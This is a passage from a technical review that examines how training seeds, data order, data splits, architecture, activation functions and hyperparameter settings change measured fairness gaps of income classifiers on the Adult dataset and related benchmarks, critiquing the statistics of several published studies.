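Ganesh and colleagues trace the instability to under-represented groups. They counted the people whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100. The share of such people was nearly twice as high among high-earning women, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, as in any other group. Two methods of estimating a network's uncertainty about each person also found the highest uncertainty for high-earning women.

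The evidence fits their explanation, but the effects of group size and closeness to the threshold are hard to separate. A prediction changes easily when the score is near 0.5, and a group the model has trouble classifying will have many such scores. A large group with many scores near 0.5 might be just as unstable. The reordering experiment is stronger evidence that the training examples matter, because the researchers changed the mix of recent examples and group accuracy changed accordingly.

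Adult meets both conditions. High-earning women are 3.6% of its records, and the 2018 logistic regression missed 45% of the ones in the test file. The order of the data should therefore matter on Adult too, though Ganesh and colleagues did not run the experiment on it.

### Can checkpoints from one run replace many runs?

If the gap depends mainly on the latest data order, and each epoch uses a new random order, then late checkpoints from one run should resemble the final models of many runs. Ganesh and colleagues propose using these checkpoints in place of repeated runs. They compared the gaps of 200 separately trained networks with the gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of a single network. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from one distribution, gave a p-value of 0.71. With samples of this size,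 a difference of up to about 0.13 would not have been statistically significant. The agreement is still fairly good, and using 50 checkpoints from one run takes a fiftieth of the computation of 50 runs.

The standard setting in these experiments was a constant learning rate. Many training schedules instead reduce the learning rate over time, and the argument for checkpoints then breaks down. A simple model shows why. Let $G_t$ be the distance of the gap after epoch $t$ from its long-run average, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the random push from that epoch's data order, with standard deviation $\sigma$:

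$$G_t = (1-k)\,G_{t-1} + k\,\varepsilon_t$$

The number $k$ grows with the learning rate. If $k$ is constant, the late epochs of one run and the last epochs of many runs have the same variance, $\sigma^2 k/(2-k)$. If $k$ is instead 0.5 for most of training and 0.005 for the last 20 epochs, the final gaps of different runs have a standard deviation of $0.52\sigma$, while the last 20 checkpoints of one run typically have one of only about $0.02\sigma$. Estimating stability from those checkpoints would make the model look more than twenty times as stable as it is.

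Real training is more complicated, but two of Ganesh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they extended one run at the usual learning rate to 3,000 epochs, the gap never settled, which they attribute to continual noise from the batches. With a constant rate of 0.0001, training was slower and did not reach the same F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, even after 1,000 epochs. Starting with a high rate and then lowering it can avoid that loss of performance while still holding the gap where the last large steps left it. Han and colleagues report that stopping training once the learning rate is low enough works well in practice. This makes the gap steadier within a single run, but it doesn't show that another run would stop at the same gap.

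Someone who trains on Adult with a decaying learning rate should therefore repeat the whole run. Even with a constant rate, checkpoints don't capture variation from the data split or the people in the test set, and they make selective reporting easy. Ganesh and colleagues found that the lowest gap improves at the same rate with more checkpoints as with more whole runs. Using the calculation for picking the best run, the lowest gap among 50 independent checkpoints is on average 2.2 standard deviations below the mean.

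### Identical seeds and misleading single runs

Training twice with the same seeds can still produce different models. Graphics processors perform many additions in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order in which the additions finish. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) measured how large such differences can become. They trained each of 22 debiasing techniques and five baselines for image recognition 16 times with the same data, settings, hardware and seed.

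The largest difference among 189 combinations of technique and fairness measure appeared on CelebA, where the demographic parity gap varied by 12.6 points, from 27.3 to 39.9, across 16 supposedly identical runs of one technique, with a standard deviation of 2.9. For the ordinary network on MS-COCO, another image dataset, the same gap varied by less than 0.1 points. In another case, normalised disparate impact was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in a second, so under a legal cut-off of 20% the first run would have passed and the second would have failed.

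Differences between training runs can be large enough to reverse a comparison between methods. Qian and colleagues tested gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10S, a dataset of small images in which colour and greyscale stand in for two social groups. They measured bias amplification, which is how much a model exaggerates the association between group and label in its training data. One run with gradient reversal scored 6.1%, and one run of the baseline scored 7.8%. Over 16 runs each, however, gradient reversal averaged 8.7% and the baseline 7.4% (p = 0.001), so anyone who compared only that pair of runs would have wrongly concluded that gradient reversal reduces bias. The same kind of reversal was possible in 14 of the 154 comparisons between a debiasing technique and its baseline.

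This seems to conflict with Ganesh and colleagues' finding that networks with quite different initial weights had similar gaps as long as they were trained on the data in the same order, since tiny rounding errors should matter even less than initial weights. Network depth probably explains the difference. Qian and colleagues trained deep image networks such as ResNet-18. Ganesh and colleagues also used CelebA, but they passed the photographs through a frozen, pretrained network and trained only a small network on its output. Data order may therefore dominate only in shallow networks. Typical networks for Adult are closer to Ganesh's than to Qian's, but the ten-layer network of Savani and colleagues is somewhere in between.

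The seed can also change which debiasing method performs better. Savani and colleagues debiased three CelebA networks, each trained with a different seed, and measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates. A method that optimises one layer at a time reached 0.762, 0.889 and 0.750. Random changes to the weights gave 0.784, 0.777 and 0.801. Layer-wise optimisation was 11 percentage points better with the second seed and worse with the other two.

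A possible reason is that some seeds produce a baseline that is harder to debias. Savani and colleagues suggest that a network whose weights rely heavily on the protected attribute will be hard to correct later. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022) reports that the results of two methods for debiasing an already trained network "can vary considerably" on Adult. One method prunes units and the other follows the gradient of a bias measure. The paper also tests both on artificial data with a controlled association between label and group. Both methods removed the bias reliably when the starting model was mildly biased, but when it was strongly biased, they sometimes failed or greatly reduced predictive performance. These experiments varied the data and not the seed, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

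### Different training and test splits

Ganesh and colleagues used the same data split throughout, and they cite Friedler and colleagues' *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019) as evidence that the split notably affects measured fairness. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) ran each debiasing method on Adult ten times, training on a random two thirds of the records and testing on the rest. More reassuringly, it describes accuracy and fairness as generally stable, with few outliers and no clear difference between methods that act before, during and after training.

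The two conclusions may differ mainly in what counts as stable. Testing on a random third of Adult gives the FNR gap a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points (0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the gap in these runs can't have varied much less than that. This variation is small when checking whether a method can cut a 17-point gap to 2 points. But it is too large for ranking two methods whose gaps differ by 2 points, unless both use the same splits or the researcher averages over many splits.

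A researcher can separate the effects of the data split and the seed by training with several seeds on each of several splits. Variation between runs on the same split then comes from the seed, and any additional variation between the split averages comes from how the records were divided.

### Averaging over models

Researchers can average over seeds in two ways. They can average the signed gaps of many models, which gives a steadier estimate of the gap to expect from a single training run. Or they can combine the models' predictions into an ensemble, which is a new model with its own gap.

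Cooper and colleagues argued for examining many models in "Arbitrariness and Social Prediction". Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), reports experiments on COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants are rearrested. Across 100 train-test splits, with 1,001 training runs for each, individual models differed a great deal. Some erred against white defendants. In one, false positives made up 21.4% of predictions for white defendants and 17.9% for non-white defendants. The average over models was close to fair.

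Stable averages can require many training runs on small datasets. For German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the dissertation used 1,000 splits with 1,001 runs each, about a million runs in all. The resulting error rates were statistically equal across groups. Adult is much larger, so its averages should stabilize with fewer runs. Its baseline gap of about 8 points in true positive rate remains after averaging over Savani and colleagues' ten seeds, with a standard error of only about half a point, not counting test-sample error.

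Feffer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness*, combined debiasing methods with standard types of ensemble because the methods' effects are often unstable across splits. Ensembles reduce the dependence on any one seed, but they can also change the gap itself. Suppose 40% of the models predict that each woman in a group of high earners earns over $50,000. The models' average true positive rate for the group is then 40%, but a majority vote lowers it to zero because most models predict that each woman earns less. Real groups are more mixed, but a vote affects only people whose predictions change from seed to seed, and on ACSIncome high-earning women are the most common among them. A debiasing method tested as an ensemble therefore needs a baseline ensemble with the same number of models.

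### A correction that barely varied

Not every debiasing step is sensitive to its seed. *Fairness Theatre* used student records from an Ontario college to test a method that corrects a finished model's predictions. The method trains simple substitute models to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces predictions that look biased. Over 20 seeds, the results by gender and residency did not change, and those for the smallest age category changed only in the third decimal place.

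All 20 seeds used the same underlying model, a set of boosted decision trees that predicts which students will complete their programme, so they vary only the randomness of the correction. A method that sets separate thresholds for women and men on Adult would look just as steady if the researcher kept one trained network, but retraining the network would bring back the seed variation described above.

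For gender, the correction left the error rates unchanged to three decimal places, so its effect could also vary very little between seeds. For residency, it widened the gap between international and domestic students with all 20 seeds. Among international students who did not complete their programme, the share that the model wrongly predicted would succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%, while the figures for domestic students stayed the same.

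## Experiments that vary architecture and activation function

Changing the architecture or activation function can move the error-rate gap by several points while accuracy barely changes. Some of that movement is the seed variation described above. The rest can come from shifts in the scores of people near the decision threshold, which change women's and men's error rates by different amounts.

### Why the gap can move when accuracy does not

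The number of units and the activation function determine how a network's score can change between training examples. For example, a ReLU unit's output keeps growing with its input, while a tanh unit's output levels off at −1 and 1. Two well-trained networks will mostly make the same predictions for people whose incomes are easy to predict, but their predictions differ more often for people with scores near 0.5.

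Suppose one network gives borderline people slightly higher scores than another does. Some people then move from a low prediction to a high one. If those who move include $h_g$ high earners and $l_g$ low earners from group $g$, out of $H_g$ and $L_g$ in the whole group, and there are $N$ people overall, then

$$\Delta FNR_g = -\frac{h_g}{H_g}, \qquad \Delta FPR_g = \frac{l_g}{L_g}, \qquad \Delta \text{Accuracy} = \frac{\sum_g (h_g - l_g)}{N}$$

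When a model's scores match real frequencies, about half of the people with scores near 0.5 are high earners. If some of these people cross the threshold, the new correct predictions and new mistakes nearly cancel, so accuracy barely changes. The false positive and false negative rates do change, and so does the gap between women and men, unless the same fraction of each group crosses.

An invented test set with roughly Adult's proportions has 1,000 women, of whom 100 are high earners, and 2,000 men, of whom 600 are. Model B scores borderline people higher than model A does, so at a threshold of 0.5 it predicts high incomes for 10 more women and 180 more men. Half of these additional predictions are correct. In the last row, B has a higher threshold and predicts high incomes for 600 people, as many as A does.

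| Model | Accuracy | FNR, women | FNR, men | FNR gap | FPR, women | FPR, men | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5 | 86.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 7.8 |
| B at 0.5 | 86.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 25.0 | 2.8% | 16.4% | 13.7 |
| B, threshold matched to A | 86.0% | 48.0% | 35.3% | 12.7 | 2.3% | 9.9% | 7.6 |

At a threshold of 0.5, B's FNR gap is 10 points larger than A's because 15% of high-earning men crossed the threshold, compared with only 5% of high-earning women. Matching the thresholds removes most of the difference. The remaining 2.3 points come from how the models rank people. B correctly classifies two more high-earning women and two fewer high-earning men than A.

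Two architectures can differ in fairness at a fixed threshold because one gives higher scores overall, which a researcher can correct without retraining, or because they rank people differently. Most of the experiments below do not separate these two causes.

### Searching for architectures on Adult

Das and Dooley (2023), in *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, used neural architecture search (NAS) to look for networks that are fair without any debiasing method. In NAS, a program tries out many designs. They searched ordinary multilayer networks, ResNets (which add a layer's input back to its output) and FT-Transformers (which let each column's representation draw on the other columns). They varied the number and size of the layers, along with the transformers' attention settings, which gave 875 possible architectures for the multilayer networks, 350 for the ResNets and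 324 for the FT-Transformers. They also varied the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and dropout.

They first drew 100 random configurations of each type of network and trained them for 10 epochs on Adult, on ACSIncome records from Pennsylvania and on COMPAS, averaging each configuration's results over six seeds. For every type of network on every dataset, the standard deviation between configurations was above 5.1 points for the demographic parity gap and above 2.3 points for accuracy. Some choices shifted the demographic parity gap by up to 40 points.

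Das and Dooley do not report how much results varied across their six seeds. In Savani and colleagues' experiments, the demographic parity gap on Adult had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across ten seeds, so an average over six seeds should have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. The spread between configurations is more than ten times that, which is too large for seeds to explain.

The spread may not be due to architecture, because the training settings changed at the same time, and a network with a low learning rate may be only half trained after 10 epochs. Many of the multilayer networks also collapsed to what Das and Dooley call the trivial solution for a heavily imbalanced dataset. On Adult, this solution predicts a low income for everyone, which gives an accuracy of 76% and a gap of zero on every measure. A few such failures are enough to produce a spread of the reported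 size. If one configuration in ten collapsed this way and the other nine all matched an ordinary network, with an accuracy of 85% and a demographic parity gap of 17 points, the standard deviations would be about 5 points for the gap and 2.7 points for accuracy.

Das and Dooley say the collapse is specific to the multilayer networks, so it probably doesn't explain the similar spread among ResNets and transformers. They dropped the multilayer networks from the rest of the study, which is unfortunate for users of Adult because most debiasing papers train that type of network.

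For the other two types, a guided search trained many configurations briefly, gave the promising ones more epochs, and looked for a good combination of balanced accuracy and a chosen fairness measure on validation records. The resulting models were on the Pareto front when plotted against 12 debiasing methods. However, those methods ran with default settings, without the benefit of a similar search.

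A second comparison is fairer because both sets of models came from searches. Models from a search for accuracy alone were sometimes slightly more accurate than models from the joint search, but had much larger demographic parity gaps. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of configuration matters. It's weaker evidence that some architectures rank women and men more fairly, because a network can also shrink its demographic parity gap by predicting fewer high incomes. In the invented example, A's demographic parity gap is 19.5 points and B's is 27.5 at the same threshold and accuracy. Optimising balanced accuracy limits this effect, because each missed high earner lowers the score substantially, but it doesn't rule it out.

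The search also found different configurations for different fairness measures, so a network chosen for a small demographic parity gap may not be a good choice for equal error rates.

### Two architectures with the same type of penalty

Jain, Huber and Elmasri (2021), in *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization*, report error rates on Adult for two architectures. Architecture 1 has two hidden layers of 108 ReLU units. Architecture 2 has layers of 108 and 324 units and uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. They arrived at Architecture 2 while trying to raise baseline accuracy, which went from 84.5% to 84.75%.

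Their debiasing method is a gap penalty. For each error rate, they divide the smaller group's rate by the larger to get a ratio $r$, which is 1 when the groups are equal, and add

$$\alpha\,(1-r)^k$$

to the loss, using a smooth approximation of $r$. Here $\alpha$ is the control parameter, and a higher power $k$ makes the penalty more lenient towards small gaps.

| Model | FPR, women | FPR, men | FPR gap | FNR, women | FNR, men | FNR gap |
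|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without debiasing | 3.19% | 12.03% | 8.8 | 40.98% | 37.39% | 3.6 |
| Architecture 1, with debiasing | 5.89% | 6.28% | 0.4 | 44.31% | 51.05% | 6.7 |
| Architecture 2, with debiasing | 6.10% | 7.08% | 1.0 | 47.85% | 48.62% | 0.8 |

The debiased rates, applied to the group counts in Adult's test file, imply accuracies of 83.5% and 83.4%, but the FNR gaps differ by 6 points. Jain and colleagues describe Architecture 1's rates as approximately equal across genders, but it ended with a larger FNR gap than the baseline, in the opposite direction.

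Architecture 2's smaller gap can't be credited to the architecture, because its heavier penalty could account for the whole difference. Jain and colleagues used $k=4$ and $\alpha=0.05$ for Architecture 1, but $k=3$ for Architecture 2, with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 for the FPR and 0.125 for the FNR. At Architecture 1's final FNR ratio of 0.87, Architecture 2's settings would make the penalty about 19 times as large.

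The baselines don't help either, because the paper gives the same undebiased rates for both architectures. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 84.5%, so they probably come from Architecture 1 alone.

Jain and colleagues do not report how much their Adult results vary across seeds. If each row is a single run and their networks vary as much as those of Savani and colleagues, two runs of one architecture would typically differ by about 2.4 points in FNR gap. The six-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it reflects the combined effect of the architecture, activation function and penalty.

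Architecture 1's result shows that a penalty on scores can miss the gap in predictions. Jain and colleagues saw this more clearly on records of people released from Florida prisons. When they raised $\alpha$ above 0.2 with a penalty on the FPR, the penalty kept falling while the actual false positive rates grew further apart. They explain that lowering a negative case's score from 0.4 to 0.1 improves the smooth, score-based measure even if a positive case's score slips from 0.51 to 0.49. Only the second change alters a prediction, and it turns a correct one into an error.

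The two architectures gave nearly the same results for demographic parity. The women's rate of high predictions rose from 34% of the men's to 99% with Architecture 1 and to almost 100% with Architecture 2, at accuracies of 82.3% and 83%. The $\alpha$ values differed here too, but only slightly (0.8 and 0.84).

### Deeper networks and random forests

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, tested whether the better of two debiasing methods stays better on another architecture, which may matter more to a researcher choosing a method than the size of the gap. One method leaves the trained model unchanged and averages its output with that of a much simpler model, which on Adult uses only years of education. The other, an earlier method called FRAPPÉ, adds a learned correction to the trained model's output.

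The main experiments on Adult used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and also a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In a repeat of the comparison with a three-layer network, the averaging method still had smaller demographic parity and equalized odds gaps than FRAPPÉ at similar accuracy.

The check supports the ranking of these two methods at one chosen setting each, but it doesn't show whether deeper networks have larger or smaller gaps. Its error bars are also little help in judging how much the two methods differ. FRAPPÉ's accuracy on Adult is reported as 82.95%, with a 95% interval of ±0.03 points. For a test set of a fifth of the records, random variation in which people are included would alone give an interval of about ±0.8 points, so the reported interval must leave out this variation.

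An earlier version of the paper reports equalized odds gaps on Adult for three established debiasing methods, each applied to a random forest and a neural network. Here the gap is the larger of two differences between groups, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate.

| Debiasing method | Random forest | Network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | 13.3 | 19.2 | 5.9 |
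| Reductions | 31.6 | 30.4 | 1.3 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 60.3 | 60.0 | 0.3 |

None of the methods comes close to equalized odds, but their order is the same in both columns, and neighbouring methods are at least 11 points apart. Replacing a forest with a network is a bigger change than adding a layer, yet it affected the results much less than the choice of method did. Reject option classification differs most between the columns. It changes predictions only for people near the threshold, where two models are most likely to disagree, so the difference fits the mechanism above. It could also be chance, since the table has no measure of spread.

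### Activation functions

McCarthy and Narayanan (2023) ran the most direct test of activation functions on Adult in *Fairness–accuracy tradeoff*. They trained networks on Adult and on data about users of a French online fashion store, changing only the activation function in the hidden layer. According to their abstract, fairness and accuracy differed notably between networks, but no activation function was fairer than another. They recommend including fairness measures in any hyperparameter search.

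The two findings are compatible if a different activation function came out ahead on each dataset or measure, but random variation between seeds could produce the same pattern. If five activation functions had identical effects and a researcher trained one network with each, a standard deviation of 1.7 points across seeds would still make the largest and smallest true positive rate gaps differ by about 4 points. The abstract doesn't give the number of runs, the fairness measures or the effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it whether the notable differences are larger than seed variation would produce.

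In theory, the activation function should affect some debiasing methods. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, studied methods that try to remove information about sex from a network's internal representation. Tanh and the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, always give different inputs different outputs. If the weighted sums also differ between people with different inputs, which they almost always do for a finite table, then those people have different representations in every layer. Cerrato and colleagues prove that such a network retains all the information about sex in its inputs, however long it trains. The proof does not cover ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so can give two different people the same representation.

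The choice between tanh and ReLU made little difference on Adult. Cerrato and colleagues trained an adversarial debiasing network in a tanh and a ReLU version on six datasets, with 15 splits of each. For every split, they tried 100 sets of hyperparameters, kept the one that predicted best without debiasing, and retrained it with control parameters from 0 to 1. They conclude that ReLU "does not drastically alter the fairness-accuracy trade-off". The exception was COMPAS, where tanh did significantly better. Although ReLU can discard information, it did not consistently do so, since classifiers found by an automated search could still predict the protected attribute from the representations of both versions.

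Cerrato and colleagues tuned each version separately, so neither had to use settings that suited the other. One of their fairness measures averages the demographic parity gap over 100 thresholds, which makes it less sensitive to the general level of the scores than a gap at 0.5. The fifteen splits should have been enough to reveal a modest effect. With the spread of 0.7 points that Han and colleagues found for the demographic parity gap, the difference between two averages over fifteen splits would have a standard error of about 0.25 points. But Cerrato and colleagues give no numerical estimate of the difference between the versions, and they did not measure error-rate gaps, which are several times noisier on Adult.

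Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, varied the activation function only in the prediction head, which turns the encoder's internal representation into a score. Their method trains the encoder, which has two ReLU layers, to give women and men similar distributions of representations. They tried a linear head, a head with 100 ReLU units and a head with 100 sigmoid units, using five random splits of Adult and two other datasets.

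Park and colleagues report that the method works well whichever head they use, with trade-offs that compare favourably with those of four other methods. They also prove that if the representations of women and men are close enough, any sufficiently smooth head will give the two groups similar average scores. The proof does not extend to predictions made at a hard threshold, because two groups with equal average scores can have different shares above 0.5 if one group's scores are more spread out.

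These results rank methods within each type of head. They are averages over five splits with no measure of spread, and all the fairness measures are versions of demographic parity. It is still unknown whether ReLU and sigmoid heads differ in FNR gap, or whether any difference would be larger than the difference between seeds.

### The case that architecture matters little

One of the main conclusions in the June 2023 version of Han and colleagues' benchmark is that "Architecture does not significantly influence fairness performance". They add that the bias lies mainly in the dataset. Their experiment varied the size of image networks, but did not vary networks for tabular data such as Adult. Making an image network larger is also a narrower change than replacing ReLU with tanh or a multilayer network with a transformer.

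Fairness results on image datasets are also noisy. Over ten runs of an ordinary network with new seeds and splits, the equal opportunity gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 1.8 points for predicting attractiveness in CelebA photographs and 2.6 points for predicting age in UTKFace, another face dataset. With ten runs each of two network sizes on UTKFace, the 95% interval for the difference between their average gaps would be roughly ±2.5 points, so an effect of one or two points would be hard to detect.

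Still, the claim deserves more weight on Adult than its own experiment justifies, because baselines from four papers with very different architectures have FNR gaps that are closer together than one might expect. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. The demographic parity gap for Jain and colleagues is calculated from their error rates and the counts in Adult's test file.

| Baseline | Hidden layers | Runs | Accuracy | FNR gap | Demographic parity gap |
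|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None | 1 | 86.0% | 8.2 | 17.2 |
| Han and colleagues | 2 of 256 units | 10 | 85.4% | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| Savani and colleagues | 10 of 32 units | 10 | 85.5% | 8.2 ± 1.7 | 19.8 ± 1.1 |
| Jain and colleagues | 2 of 108 units | Not stated | 84.5% | 3.6 | 17.9 |

Across networks with zero to ten hidden layers, three of the four FNR gaps are within 0.3 points of each other. The fourth is 1.5 standard deviations below Han and colleagues' mean, so a single run of their network could easily have produced it. The agreement between the first three is partly luck, because the difference between the two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 1 point. The true effect could still be 2 points. An effect of 5 points or more on the average baseline is unlikely, unless differences in data preparation cancelled it out.

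The demographic parity gaps agree less well. Savani and colleagues' average is 3.1 points higher than Han and colleagues', and the standard error of that difference, based on variation across seeds and splits, is only 0.4 points. Depth or data preparation could explain the difference. The ten-layer network may also predict high income for more people, which would widen its gap even if it ranked everyone in the same order as the two-layer network.

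## Experiments that vary regularisation and training settings

Two teams using the same architecture can still regularise and train it differently. These choices determine how closely the network fits its training data, which matters most for small groups. Adult's supplied training file has only about 1,180 high-earning women, 3.6% of its records, so a network can fit them badly without raising its overall loss much.

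### How a training setting can change the gap

Weight decay penalises large weights. A pattern that helps to classify thousands of men lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty, but a pattern that picks out a few hundred high-earning women may not. More weight decay can therefore raise the false negative rate (FNR) more for women than for men. With too little weight decay, the network can memorise individual women, so the FNR gap looks small on the training records but stays large on the test file. Dropout also makes rare patterns harder to learn, because they may depend on a few units that are often switched off.

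Strong regularisation can also act like a higher decision threshold. About 24% of the people in Adult are high earners. Suppose weight decay pulls everyone's log-odds, $\log(s/(1-s))$ for a score $s$, towards those of a 24% score, leaving a fraction $\lambda$ of the original distance. A person then reaches a score of 0.5 only if their original score was at least $t$, where

$$\log\frac{t}{1-t} = 1.15\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right)$$

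The value of $t$ is 0.76 when $\lambda$ is one half and 0.97 when $\lambda$ is one quarter. The model still ranks people in the same order but predicts fewer high incomes. If the shrinkage is strong enough, it predicts a low income for everyone, so every gap is zero.

Stopping early and training at a low learning rate for a fixed number of epochs have a similar effect, because a network usually learns the common patterns first. A high learning rate lets the network fit more in the same time, but the last few batches move the gap further. Small batches also add noise. A batch of 128 records from Adult contains 4.6 high-earning women on average, while more than half of all batches of 16 contain none.

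On ACSIncome, Ganesh and colleagues found that the fairness gap varied over a wider range with batches of 16 than with batches of 128. Raising the learning rate tenfold also widened the range. Batches of 1,024 made the gap steadier, but training was slower and the F1 score stayed noticeably lower even after 1,000 epochs.

### Tuning ordinary settings under a fairness limit

If these settings change the gap, a researcher can search for settings that make it small. Perrone, Donini and colleagues, in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, did this without any debiasing method. Bayesian optimisation trains a few configurations, fits a statistical model that predicts the accuracy of untried ones, and uses it to choose which to train next. The usual rule picks the configuration $x$ with the highest expected improvement, $EI(x)$, over the best accuracy so far. Perrone and colleagues fitted another model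 to the fairness gap $c(x)$ and multiplied by the probability that the gap is within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$cEI(x) = EI(x)\,P(c(x) \le \epsilon)$$

Until the search finds a configuration within the limit, it uses the probability alone.

One study tuned random forests on Adult with a limit of 5 percentage points on the demographic parity gap. Its search method reached its best fair model five times faster than random search did. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation sometimes kept testing accurate but unfair forests and never met the limit. In one example run, the only fair forests that random search found were no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

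Another experiment compared a tuned linear model with five debiasing methods at a limit of 10 points, with 100 rounds of tuning for each method.

| Method | Error on Adult's validation records |
|---|---|
| FERM, a fairness constraint during training | 16.4% ± 1.0 |
| Tuning ordinary settings only | 17.5% ± 0.7 |
| SMOTE, which drops the sex column and rebalances the data | 17.8% ± 0.5 |
| Zafar's fairness constraint during training | 18.7% ± 0.1 |
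| FERM as a preprocessing step | 22.8% ± 1.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7% ± 0.1 |

Tuning alone did about as well as SMOTE and better than three of the other methods. The adversarial result is weak evidence about adversarial debiasing in general, because its 23.7% error is also that of a model that predicts a low income for everyone. The debiased model that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 had an error of 15.5%, and its confusion matrices give a demographic parity gap of 10.0 points, almost exactly at the limit used here. The version in this comparison probably failed to train properly at the settings that met the limit.

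Perrone and colleagues chose and scored their models on the same validation records. This matters little for demographic parity, because the gap measured on 30% of Adult's records has a standard error of only about 0.6 points. But they also ran searches that limited the true positive rate gap to 5 points, and that gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A model that meets the limit on validation records could easily have a true gap of 7 points.

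In another experiment they limited the false positive rate, true positive rate and demographic parity gaps to 5 points each, all at once, and report that the search lost relatively little accuracy. These limits favour models that predict few high incomes. If women and men had equal error rates, Adult's demographic parity gap would be 19.5 points multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Keeping the gap within 5 points would then require a true positive rate no more than 26 points above the false positive rate. For men in the undebiased 2018 model, the difference was 54 points. A search can exceed 26 points by giving women slightly higher true and false positive rates than men, which the limits allow.

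### Which settings mattered most

Perrone and colleagues trained 1,000 random configurations of each type of model on each dataset and estimated how much of the variation in the demographic parity gap each setting explained. For random forests, the most important setting was the maximum tree depth. For linear models it was regularisation strength, and for boosted trees it was the L1 penalty (which pushes small weights to exactly zero) or the number of trees. For neural networks it was the initial learning rate, ahead of the number of layers, their sizes, the activation function and weight decay. The results for the true positive rate gap were similar.

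These experiments suggest that regularisation makes a model less able to tell women from men. In a linear model with weight $w_s$ on sex, changing a person's recorded sex shifts their score by $w_s$, so it can alter the prediction only for people whose score is within $w_s$ of the threshold. Shrinking $w_s$ leaves fewer such people. But this reasoning depends on sex being unrelated to the other columns, and in Adult the relationship column reveals the sex of every husband and wife. Weight decay can shift weight from the sex column to the relationship column and leave the gap between women and men much the same.

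For neural networks, undertraining may explain more. The learning rates ranged from 0.000001 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws were below 0.0001, and every network trained for the software's default number of epochs. At the lowest rate, a network takes about 34,000 steps of roughly a millionth each, which moves a weight by only about 0.03. Such a network has learned almost nothing and probably makes the same prediction for nearly everyone. The learning rate's high importance could therefore reflect the difference between trained and untrained networks, which is little help in choosing between 0.001 and 0.003.

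### How far the gap ranges at similar accuracy

A search that discards inaccurate models avoids most of this problem. In *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022) looked for the fairest and least fair settings of five scikit-learn models, none of them a neural network. Their program starts from the default settings and changes one at a time. It keeps a configuration if its accuracy is no more than 1 point below the default's and no earlier configuration has both higher accuracy and a more extreme fairness gap. They ran each search ten times, for four hours each time.

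The table gives their results on Adult for women and men. The average odds gap is the mean of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Average odds gap | Average odds gap within 1 point of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.0–85.7% | 5.5–18.9 | 7.0–14.6 |
| Decision tree | 79.2–84.9% | 0.3–32.1 | 5.8–13.2 |
| Logistic regression | 79.6–81.1% | 0.3–12.4 | 0.7–12.0 |
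| Discriminant analysis | 79.1–80.2% | 0.9–14.8 | 0.9–11.1 |
| Support vector machine | 65.6–81.3% | 0.0–32.6 | 0.2–13.3 |

The last column is the most informative, because it excludes models that are fair only because they predict badly. Even in that column, the gap varies by 7 to 13 points across settings. Some of this range is noise, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest gaps among many models. A forest's training noise is probably smaller than a network's, because a forest averages many trees. If the noise in a forest's measured gap had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, half of what Savani and colleagues found for the true positive rate gap of their networks, and all 620 forests in an average search had the same true gap, the highest and lowest measured gaps would still differ by about 5 points. The observed difference was 13.4 points.

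To find which settings were responsible, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues grouped the configurations by accuracy and gap, then trained a small decision tree to predict the group from the settings. For random forests, two settings appeared in nearly all of the 180 decision trees they trained across four datasets. One limits how many columns the forest considers at each split, and stricter limits went with larger gaps. The other sets the minimum share of the training data in each leaf, the end of a branch, where a tree makes its prediction. They explain that a large minimum favours the majority because small groups are outvoted in every leaf.

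That effect can be strong on Adult. With a minimum leaf size of 10%, each leaf holds at least 3,663 of the 36,632 training records. Only about 1,330 of those records are high-earning women, so no leaf could consist mostly of them. The forest could identify them as high earners only by grouping them with high-earning men.

Tuning may barely improve on the default settings, even when fairness varies widely across settings. In a six-minute search for the smallest true positive rate gap, the random forest's gap went from 5.4 points at its default settings to 5.0 ± 1.0, with no change in accuracy. The default was already near the fair end of a range that reached 32.3 points.

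Logistic regression improved much more, from 9.7 points to 0.1, while accuracy fell from 80.5% to 80.2%. But Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues measured the 0.1 on the same records they used for the search. On a new sample of the same size, even a model with perfectly equal rates would show a gap of about 2 points on average. Their logistic regression is also a weak baseline, more than 5 points less accurate than the one Zhang and colleagues trained on Adult, probably because the two teams prepared the data differently.

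### A newer search that also changes the data

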